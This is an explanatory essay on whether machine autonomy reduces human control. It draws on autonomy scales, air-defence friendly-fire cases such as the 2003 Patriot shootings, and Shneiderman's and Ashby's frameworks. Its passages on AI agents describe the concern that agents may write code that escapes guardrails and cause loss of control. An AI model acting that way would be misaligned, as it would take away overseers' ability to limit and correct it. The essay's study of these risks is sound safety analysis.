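# Machine autonomy and human control: whether one must fall as the other rises, and what better human-machine interaction can do

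## What autonomy and control mean, and the two claims at issue

Human control of autonomous machines is a subject in engineering, psychology, law and AI safety. It concerns how people keep machines in line with what they want when those machines act for stretches of time without a person directing each step. Such machines include autopilots, naval guns that fire at incoming missiles, self-driving cars and AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking many steps and using tools.

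Two claims are at issue in this debate. The first is that giving a machine more autonomy does not by itself reduce human control over it. The second is that better human-machine interaction makes people better supervisors but does not overcome human limits of attention, speed and understanding. Much of the disagreement over both claims is about words, because writers use "autonomy" for several different properties and "control" for powers that different people hold over different things at different times.

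### Automation, autonomy and capability

A history of the term "automation" from MITRE, a US research organisation, begins with a 1956 definition, the "replacement of man by machine or use of machines to control machines", and then gives a widely accepted one from 1991, "a process that controls a function or task without human intervention." The 1991 definition combines automation with independence from people, but a pocket calculator automates arithmetic completely and still does nothing until somebody presses a key. It is simpler to define automation as a machine's performance of a function that a person performed or could perform, and to keep "autonomy" for how far the machine operates without people.

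Even then, the word covers two things, which Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues separate in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013): self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them do. Because a mistake could have had such serious consequences, a large team of engineers managed them closely from Earth. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine freedom in a situation it can't handle. Both properties depend on the job. A household thermostat has plenty of each in a living room but would fail outdoors in Antarctica.

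The two claims need a definition of autonomy that does not settle them in advance. If autonomy simply meant freedom from outside control, more autonomy would mean less control by definition, and no evidence from cockpits or cars would be needed. Wheeler comes close to that usage in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. Wheeler describes self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as autonomous in the mild sense that people cede some significant degree of control to them. But the chapter also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that one can sometimes control a self-controlling thing by controlling the outside factors that lead it, through its own mechanisms, to act in predictable ways.

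Autonomy here means the extent to which a machine carries out a function without human involvement while it runs. This is close to self-directedness, but it doesn't take into account what people set beforehand.

Autonomy in this sense describes functions, and only loosely whole machines. A car may steer and brake by itself while the passenger picks the destination. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, give the example of a nuclear power plant, where electronics trigger the main safeguards in an extreme emergency, while the staff take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening failures entirely themselves. The legal debate about weapons also ties autonomy to particular functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once somebody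 has activated it. A guided missile that steers itself to a target its human controller has picked is highly automated in flight, but most writers do not count it as an autonomous weapon.

Capability is a separate matter again. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they point out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A weak agent can have a lot, if its task is simple and well marked out. To make the point they hold one imaginary agent fixed, with the same model, the same tools and the same request (to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), and change only the user's role:

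- As an operator, the user plans and runs the research and calls on the agent for summaries or snippets of code.
- As a collaborator, the user shares the plan with the agent and can take over any part of its work at any time.
- As a consultant, the user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that calls for a sign-off.
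- As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

The user's hold on the running work shrinks at every step down this list. That is no discovery about agents, since the user's role is what defines each level. (The word "operator" is also a trap. In most of the literature the operator is the person who supervises a machine while it runs, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is a user who does most of the work.)

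Feng and colleagues propose to measure an agent's autonomy through "assisted evaluation", which starts the agent on a set of tasks with no user, then adds human help until the agent passes some threshold of success. The least help that suffices gives the agent's level. But an agent that needs less help is, other things equal, more capable, so the test seems to measure self-sufficiency, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy. The distinction is still a good one, though it is hard to measure.

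Autonomy doesn't require AI either. *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024) describes the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, guns from the 1970s that defend ships at close range. Once a person switches them on, they search for, track and fire at whatever matches a preset profile, without AI. Schraagen argues that adding AI that could tell friend from foe might make such a gun more intelligent, but hardly more autonomous.

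### Levels, stages and the loop

The best-known scale of machine autonomy has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report reviewed how people could control the arms and sensors of remote undersea vehicles with varying amounts of help from a computer.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
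| 1 | Carries out the job after the hand-over | Every decision up to the hand-over |
| 2 | Works out the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Taking or ignoring the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Deciding whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and does it on approval | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives notice in time for a veto | Stopping it |
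| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Nothing |

Up to level 6, the levels in this table differ in who chooses and who acts. From level 7 to level 9, the computer always does the whole job, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out. The table also puts machine autonomy and human control on a single scale, so that more of one means less of the other. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman later criticised this feature.

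Bradshaw and colleagues also object to levels of autonomy because it is not always clear which of two actions is "higher", and because a machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness, so it has no obvious place on a single scale. They quote a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, which recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels. The board reasoned that a mission consists of many changing functions, often running at the same time, and that people and computers can divide each one differently.

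*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) had already partly answered this objection. It splits a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. An air-defence system might gather and sort radar tracks with no help, leave the decision to fire entirely to an officer, and then aim and launch by itself. A single number for that system would average the levels of very different stages. Designers can also use the model to consider which stages to automate and how far. It starts from the premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

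Military and legal writers mostly use three coarser categories, based on a person's relation to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop approves each action. A person on the loop can override a machine that acts on its own. A person off the loop cannot intervene once the machine is running. Level 5 of the scale puts a person in the loop, and level 6 puts a person on the loop.

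These terms do not correspond neatly to "autonomous", and official definitions differ. Schraagen stresses that the US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. NATO defines an autonomous system as one that functions "without outside intervention", though within programmed parameters. A gun with a person on the loop is therefore clearly autonomous under the US definition, but less clearly so under NATO's.

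### Control, and three questions to ask about it

Control is a person's power to make a machine's behaviour, or its results, fit what the person intends. It does not require power over everything that affects the result. Wheeler, again following Dennett, gives the example of a footballer who cannot control the wind but can allow for it, and even use it, to bend a free kick into the goal. Control is also different from taking part, because a person may be busy at the controls and still fail to get the result they want.

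Some writers call for a stronger standard, "meaningful human control", which requires enough control to keep a machine's behaviour responsive to human reasons and a person responsible for it. They disagree about exactly what this involves.

For machines that run partly by themselves, the classic account of what a controlling person does is Thomas Sheridan's. It starts from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, subordinates turn them into detailed actions, and the subordinates report back in summary. Supervisory control is the same relation with a computer in the subordinate's place. A lift attendant who sees a late passenger and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic doors is exercising it in its simplest form. Sheridan and Hennessy list five tasks:

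1. Plan: decide what the computer should do, and when it should stop.
2. Teach, or instruct: program the plan into the computer.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments to its settings.
4. Intervene: break into the automatic operation to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
5. Learn: draw from the experience whatever will make the next plan better.

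Sheridan later listed six functions on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), replacing teaching with "programming" and making the diagnosis of problems a separate step. When the functions happen matters more than how many there are. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a fast cycle within monitoring, a slower one between intervening and instructing, and a slow one from learning back to planning. Monitoring and intervening make up live supervision, which is watching a machine while it acts, with the power to approve, stop or correct it. During planning and teaching, people set advance limits, which are the rules, permissions and boundaries in place before the machine acts.

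Because many people, tasks and moments are involved, the claim that "humans are in control" is vague unless we specify who controls which variable, and when.

Before a close-in naval gun is active, its operators set the minimum and maximum speed and the angles of approach that mark something as a threat. This gives them control over the class of things the gun will shoot at, but they do not choose the particular object. While the gun runs, they can shut it down, so they have some control over whether it keeps firing. But the gun will also destroy a friendly aircraft that matches the profile, so control over the class does not amount to control over the outcome. Whether the crew controls the gun therefore depends on which variable and what time one means.

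Control may also lie with a programmer, or with the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that decides where, when and under which limits a machine runs. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, divides control measures into those that act on the weapon's parameters, such as the types of target it may attack, those that act on the environment in which a force uses it, and those that work through human supervision. A commander who clears civilians from an area before activating a weapon is exercising control through the environment, without altering the weapon.

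### The two claims

The exact wording of the first claim is *giving a machine more autonomy does not by itself reduce human control over it.* This contradicts the universal rule that whenever a machine's autonomy over some function goes up, human control over the machine goes down. One sound counterexample to that rule is enough to prove the claim, however many cases there are in which control did fall.

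The counterexample must be sound, and we can use the three questions to check it. The machine must carry out more of the function without people while it runs, not just become more capable, and the same person's control over the same variable must not have dropped. If a pilot loses control of the flight path while the airline gains control of the arrival time, control has shifted between people and between variables, which proves nothing until someone specifies whose control is at stake and over what.

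It is hard to tell what autonomy does "by itself", because designers who raise a machine's autonomy usually make other changes too, such as removing a display, cutting the crew or adding an alarm. Any loss or gain of control that follows may come from those changes. If control held steady only because the designers also fitted a better brake, the case would still be a counterexample to the rule that more autonomy always means less control, but it would not show how much control would have been lost without the brake.

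The first claim is therefore modest, though it is easily mistaken for a stronger one. It could be true even if more autonomy reduced human control in nine systems out of ten. It leaves open how often the two trade off, how steeply, and whether designers can do anything about it. Those questions are probably more useful to anyone deciding whether to deploy a particular machine.

The second claim is that *better interaction between people and machines makes people better supervisors but does not lift them above human limits of attention, speed and understanding.* Human-machine interaction here means the exchange of information and commands between operator and machine, including interfaces, alerts, explanations and training. The claim is compatible with very large improvements. An alarm might cut the time an operator needs to notice a fault from four seconds to one, but the operator still could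 not stop a process that does its damage in a tenth of a second. Evidence against the claim would have to show that some form of interaction let people supervise well no matter how fast, numerous or complicated the machine's actions became, not just that an interface helped.

Sheridan and Hennessy wrote in 1984 that a supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it, and may be unable to take in all the factors that bear on a decision even with access to all the information. They therefore advised designers to build systems that give the supervisor only the information needed for a decision, present it in the most understandable form, draw attention to conditions such as failures, and suggest courses of action or show their likely results.

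The first three items help a person see and grasp more, while the fourth hands part of the judgement to the machine. A supervisor who follows a good suggestion gets a better result but may not understand more. They may only be relying on a second machine that they cannot check, and a test that scores only the results would not distinguish this reliance from better understanding.

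## The view that more autonomy means less control

Many people who write about autonomous weapons, and more recently about AI agents, hold that a person gives up control over whatever a machine decides, so every increase in autonomy reduces control. The everyday argument for this view is strong. An officer who only switches a weapon on and watches knows less about what each shot will hit, and where and when, than one who approves every shot, and has less time to stop a bad one. If the weapon works well for a few years, the army may also assign someone less experienced to supervise it.

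The case that more autonomy means less control mixes three arguments. In the definitional version, control is direct intervention, so nobody controls what they have delegated. In the causal version, autonomy puts time, distance and unpredictability between a person's decision and its effects. In the historical version, delegation gradually erodes control. Each argument needs different evidence, and one could be right while the others are wrong.

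### Control as direct intervention

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), who want military robots to have more autonomy, clearly state the definitional version of this view. In *Meaningful Human Command*, they propose that armed forces replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", because they see an inherent conflict between control and autonomy. They define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. It seems paradoxical to them to deploy an autonomous system and then restrict its autonomy to meet that requirement.

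Hepworth and colleagues use mission command as their model. In this practice, which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander says what subordinates must achieve and why, sets the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to them. Australian military doctrine already distinguishes command, which covers responsibility, authority and leadership, from control, which is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders. The researchers also have practical reasons for the change. An enemy can jam the radio link that a controlling operator needs, and having a human check every action sacrifices the speed that made the machine attractive.

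A fictional rescue illustrates the idea. A commander orders a driverless ground vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle's software offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered track. The commander puts concealment ahead of speed and asks for a report and a recommendation if any detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle cannot get its message through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

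This commander had a good deal of control, if control means the power to get the results they intended. They chose the destination, the route and the priorities, and with a working radio they could have refused the detour. Hepworth and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they write that "a set of controls" bounds and shapes the machine's behaviour. The conflict they see between autonomy and control exists only under their narrower definition of control.

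The commander did lose control of the detour, but it does not follow that they lost control of the mission. Someone who holds the view can reply that the narrow definition stops commanders from overstating their control. The 5% limit failed when it was needed, and approving a detour already under way is not the same as being able to refuse it. A designer could also have made the vehicle stop and wait when the link failed, which would have kept the limit in force at some risk to the wounded soldier.

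Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument by definition about AI agents. A table in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* lists five levels of agent and who is in control at each. At the lowest level, the AI model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and the human is in control. At higher levels the model determines when functions run, then how they run, then which ones run and whether to continue. At the top level it writes and runs new code, and the system is listed as in control. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that more autonomy means ceding more human control, but, as with Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, this follows from how the levels are defined. Their further argument, that the risk to people also rises, does not depend on the table's wording.

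### Distance between a decision and its effects

The causal version is more informative because it could turn out to be false. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a 2018 meeting with independent experts, states it carefully. Because something in the surroundings triggers an autonomous weapon's attack, the user doesn't know which specific target it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC holds that as the task and surroundings become more complex, people need more direct human control and can tolerate less autonomy, especially where lives are at risk.

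The paper separates reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well people can predict its performance in a particular circumstance. It then distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing the outcome. A gun with simple rules works in a predictable way, but what it hits still depends on what flies past. Machine learning makes the process hard to predict as well.

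A person on the loop can recover some control, but only if they understand the situation well, have enough time to act, and have a working link or switch. The ICRC treats this kind of supervision as an absolute minimum and warns that it is not a complete solution, partly because supervisors tend to trust machines too much and lose track of events.

The same paper concedes that limits on the task, the surroundings, the running time and the area make the results of using an autonomous system more predictable. It cites a SIPRI count of 49 existing weapons that met the ICRC's definition of autonomous. Armed forces used them mainly against objects such as incoming missiles, in places such as the open sea or the edges of bases, and mostly for short periods. A ship's gun is as autonomous over an empty sea as beside a busy airport, but its crew can be far surer of what it will hit over the empty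 sea. The same amount of autonomy can therefore go with very different amounts of control over the result.

Speed creates another exception. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the US Army's Patriot air defence system, is largely pessimistic about automation. But Hawley argues in *Patriot Wars* that a large salvo of ballistic missiles clearly requires it, because operators who managed each engagement closely could not keep up. Commanders who insisted on approving every shot would have less control over whether incoming missiles landed, even though they had more say over each launch.

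The ICRC replies that such cases are narrow. It doubts that anyone could use autonomous weapons lawfully in "all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments", and environments in war rarely stay simple for long. That seems right for many weapons, but it means the causal version describes a tendency, whose strength depends on the surroundings, the pace of events and the limits in force.

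Mitchell and colleagues apply the causal argument to AI agents and conclude that risks grow as users cede control. They collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and grouped them under 14 values, such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They then judged how the risks and benefits under each value change as autonomy rises. They argue that steps that look safe one at a time can combine into something harmful, and that guardrails cover only the scope people gave them, while an agent can keep creating new processes outside it. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can reach and can, for example, stop it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can open security holes that no developer foresaw. They accept semi-autonomous agents but conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous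 ones.

They reached this view by structured argument and did not compare rates of harm at different levels of autonomy. They also found that some benefits rise with autonomy, including assistance, efficiency and relevance. Risk can also rise without any loss of control. For example, connecting an agent to a bank account makes a mistake more harmful even if the user's power to direct and stop the agent stays the same. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites earlier work for a related worry, that people's sense of agency falls as AI systems become more autonomous, though feeling in charge is different from having the power to change what happens.

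Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy differently in their paper's table and text. The table puts any agent that writes and runs new code at the top level, but the text defines full autonomy as doing so "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes code inside a sealed test environment is therefore fully autonomous by the table's definition but not by the text's. If full autonomy means that no limits hold, loss of control follows directly, and the harder question is whether limits do hold. Mitchell and colleagues answer that developers often cannot tell whether an agent might find a way around a guardrail, so they call for new methods of checking. This is a reasonable objection to relying on weak limits, but it doesn't show that all limits are weak.

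They close with a false alarm from 1980, when US computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Those people had independent information and enough time to use it, but air defence crews often lack both.

### Erosion by degrees in air defence

According to the historical version, each act of delegation may be reasonable, but over the years these acts together leave the operator with little real power. The fullest study of this is Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They chose air defence because armed forces have been automating it for decades, and at least 89 of them now use automated systems for it. They focus on the operator's control over the decision to fire at a specific target.

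Bode and Watts catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems. They then examined how people and machines interacted in four systems involved in disasters:

- the American Aegis system, with which a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988
- the Buk system that brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014
- the Tor-M1 system with which Iranian forces destroyed Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020
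- the American Patriot system, which destroyed two friendly jets in 2003.

Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in some situations, because the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and because repeated delegation to machines has turned operators from active controllers into passive monitors. They call the remaining role minimal but impossibly complex, because an operator has little to do until the system fails and must then understand the failure within seconds. Armed forces have also come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly defending it. Bode and Watts fear that this habit will undercut talks on a treaty about autonomous weapons, which they support. They argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets, where it is weak, and the situation around them, and can question its output.

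The Tor-M1 operator met few of these conditions. Iranian forces were on their highest alert and had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar picture and, by the Iranian account, tried to get authorisation from superiors but could not reach them. The operator's missiles killed all 176 people on the airliner.

A study of disasters can show how control fails, but it can't show how often it fails or whether crews with less automation would have done better. Automation's role in these cases is also uncertain. Bode and Watts could not establish whether the Buk or the Tor-M1 was in automatic mode, and they think the Iranian account points to manual mode. In the Iran Air case, they find that the crew trusted the machine too little, disregarding correct information from its instruments.

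Bode and Watts can answer that the mode matters less than it seems, because even in manual mode a person decides from a picture the machine has assembled. This describes what the operator faced convincingly, but it is weaker as evidence about delegation. The short range of the Tor-M1's radar limited the operator to ten seconds, and an operator with no automation would have had no longer.

### The 2003 Patriot shootings

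The Patriot case is better evidence, because several inquiries examined it and Hawley had followed the system since the late 1970s. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one as an aircraft or some type of missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and misclassification is more likely. Hawley recalls that when the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. The Army then upgraded the system to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle every step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi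 Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came away very confident in it. Afterwards, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. As the historical version predicts, each step had a reason, but together they left operators much less able to intervene.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were against enemy ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

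On the night of 22 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software used flight path, among other characteristics, and the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles found worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

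The crew had about one minute to decide. They could check the symbol on their screen and whether the aircraft answered the identification signal, which it didn't. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded. The crew couldn't see the wider air picture either, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They launched the missile, in line with their rules for self-defence. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

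The Ministry of Defence listed eight contributing factors, including the broad criteria, the rules of engagement, the transponder, the routing of aircraft, and training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The list also includes "autonomous" operation of the battery, which here means that the battery was isolated from headquarters, not that the machine was independent of its crew. US Central Command put more weight on the aircraft. It attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the battery crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

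**The F/A-18.** After the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track on 2 April. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

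Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. Two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, became more confident because of one another's reports, and the command centre then ordered two missiles launched. A Central Command spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort after launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details.

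The difference matters for the trade-off view. If Hawley is right, the tactical director lost control of the decision to fire because an order's effect depended on a mode the director had forgotten or never knew about. If Central Command is right, people made the decision on bad information. In the Tornado case, too, the crew launched the missile themselves, but they relied on the software's classification.

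The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's overall performance and judged its defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, with eight of nine engagements confirmed as successes and the ninth probable. It attributed the friendly-fire incidents to poor electronic identification, weak information sharing between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board recommended more operator oversight and control.

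Its figures also help explain how a fairly accurate classifier could be so dangerous. The 60 or so Patriot units deployed may have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could lead a unit to fire on one. Two mistakes are very few against that total, but a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often the system is right when it reports a missile. Two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, and that figure leaves out false alarms where crews held their fire.

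### Bad design or a general law

Many of these failures look avoidable. Hawley's earlier review for the Army, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), says that control shifted "by degrees" from people operating the system to people supervising it, which supports Bode and Watts. But the review traces the shootings to "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers and users automated functions with little attention to which tasks this left for operators, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but training did not cover this and consisted largely of rote drills. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise attributes the contrast between the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis to organisational policy and procedure. Several causes of the Tornado's loss, such as the missing codes and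 the failed transponder, could have misled the crew of a much less automated system.

Bode and Watts answer that focusing on human mistakes distracts from how the technology structures the decision. A person who has a minute to decide, and little information besides the machine's own classification, has the final say in name only. The Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* similarly calls Patriot's main human shortfall a "loss of effective control". Effective control here means that operators, not the automated system, make the final decision to fire.

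Hawley also doubts that better training would be enough. He considers it in many respects unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The general who requested the Army's review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

People who hold the historical version of this view can also argue that a fix helps little if organisations don't make it. Hawley had set out the dangers in a 1992 working paper, and after the shootings a member of the Army's investigating team said the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army did begin teaching crews to question the system's classifications, and it added oversight of decisions to fire. But in 2013 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

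This is good evidence about what armed forces tend to do when a machine seems to work. It is weaker evidence that more autonomy always means less control, because the Army changed its training, its crews and its level of automation over the same years, and the published inquiries do not separate the effects of these changes. Separating them would require comparing crews with the same training, information and time to decide, some using automatic mode and some not.

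Delegation can also be reversed. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required them to get its specific approval for each engagement. That restored human control over the decision to shoot, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. Hawley judges that the change in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

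## The view that autonomy and control can rise together

The restrictions on Patriot gave people back the decision to fire but took away much of the defence. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that many designers wrongly believe they must make a similar choice between autonomy and control, because they learned to picture human control and computer automation as two ends of a single line, as on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Shneiderman says he printed that line in a textbook too.

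### Two axes instead of one

Shneiderman replaces the line with a square. Automation runs from low to high along the bottom and human control from low to high up the side, so a design can combine any level of one with any level of the other.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano, bicycle | Digital camera, lift |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Pacemaker, airbag |

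A phone camera sets its own aperture and focus and corrects for shaking hands and poor light. The screen previews the picture, and the user can reframe it, turn off the flash or edit the result afterwards. The camera sometimes focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, but a user who knows how can fix this by touching the right spot on the screen. In a lift, the passenger presses a button for a floor, a light confirms the choice and a display shows the lift's progress. Software decides which of several lifts to send, the doors open only at a floor, and firefighters have override controls.

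A pacemaker must act too quickly for anyone to step in, so people influence it through careful design, long testing and monitoring of the devices in use. People who use a piano want to play it themselves. Clocks and mousetraps do little, and their owners have few ways to adjust them.

Shneiderman says the goal is "often, but not always" the top right corner, where automation and human control are both high. Machines can handle predictable tasks, such as changing gear in a car, almost entirely on their own. Poorly understood tasks in changing surroundings need both high automation and high control, and Shneiderman counts these as a research frontier. According to the reviewer in HFES's *Book Review* (2022), Shneiderman's later book on the subject aims for the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervisory control. That wording leaves open the possibility that more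 automation reduces control beyond some point.

Shneiderman also works through four designs for one job, giving morphine to a patient in severe pain:

- A simple drip delivers a fixed amount (low automation, low control).
- A more automated device chooses the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, though these sensors can't assess the pain the patient feels (high automation, low control).
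- A device with a trigger lets the patient ask for more. It blocks repeat doses, typically for 6 to 10 minutes, and caps the total over one to four hours (low automation, high control).
- The preferred design keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to set a suitable dose, explains its limits to the patient, and reports to a hospital centre that watches hundreds of such devices (both high).

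The patient may not have as much control with the fourth device as with the third. The patient squeezes a trigger in both cases, but the fourth device determines more of the dose that follows. Whether control rises or falls depends on what the patient cares about, since the fourth device may well give more control over pain but probably gives less over the dose. Shneiderman offers no way to measure either axis and lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to do, so placing a device on the square is a matter of judgement.

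Two edges of the square are danger zones. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Shneiderman writes that MCAS depended on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and that its designers believed the system could not fail. The manual therefore did not mention it, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override.

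"Excessive" seems the wrong word here. An ordinary autopilot does far more of the flying than MCAS did, and airline crews use one on most flights. The faults Shneiderman describes, a single point of failure and a manual that didn't mention the software, don't concern how much the machine does.

At the other extreme, excessive human control leaves people free to make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman's remedy is the interlock, a device that blocks an action under set conditions. A jet's reverse thrusters, for example, engage only after a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground. Some train systems stop drivers from taking curves too fast. Pilots and train drivers almost never want the options these interlocks remove, so they lose little control that matters to them. An ignition lock with a breath test, however, stops drunk drivers from doing something they want to do,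 reducing their control to protect other people.

### How delegation can increase control

Shneiderman's examples suggest that autonomy and control can both be high, but they don't explain why handing work to a machine should ever increase a person's control. The law of requisite variety, a mathematical result from the 1950s, helps explain this. It was formulated by W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things). Under this law, a regulator, meaning anything that acts to hold an outcome steady against disturbances, needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it meets.

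A dial has six positions in a circle, numbered 0 to 5. The pointer starts at 0, something knocks it forward by zero to five steps, and a person wants it back at 0. If the person can only leave the pointer alone or turn it back one step, they do best to turn it back after a knock of one, three or five steps and to leave it otherwise. The pointer then ends at 0, 2 or 4, and returns to 0 after only two of the six possible knocks. If the person could turn it back by any number of steps from zero to five, they could always return it to 0.

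No cleverness in choosing between the two responses can do better than three outcomes. Ashby assumes that if the response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, which is true of the dial. With six disturbances and two responses, the person must use one of the responses for at least three disturbances, and those three end in three different places. In general, if there are *D* disturbances and *R* responses, the number of different outcomes is at least *D*/*R*, rounded up. Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

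log(outcomes) ≥ log(disturbances) − log(responses)

With six responses, the minimum number of outcomes falls to one. The regulator reaches that minimum only if it has the right six responses and picks the right one each time.

If a motor that can make all six moves turns the dial instead, and the person sets only the target, the machine has more autonomy because nobody touches the dial while it runs. Delegating the responses also gives the person more control over the result, because they now get the position they want after every knock instead of after a third of them.

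Speed matters as much as the number of moves. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) count too little reaction time or reach as a form of insufficient variety. Someone who knows all six moves but has time for only two is no better off than someone who knows two. An air defence crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles is in this position.

Chin and colleagues list three further conditions for control, and the dial example shows why each is needed. People must be able to set and change goals, so the motor's owner needs a way to move the target from 0 to 3. The system must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, because a motor that misreads the knock will turn the pointer the wrong way. The goals of the system's parts must also fit its overall goal. A motor with six moves can hold the pointer at 4 just as well when its owner wants it elsewhere, since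 Ashby's law sets a minimum for what regulation requires but does not determine whose goal the regulator serves.

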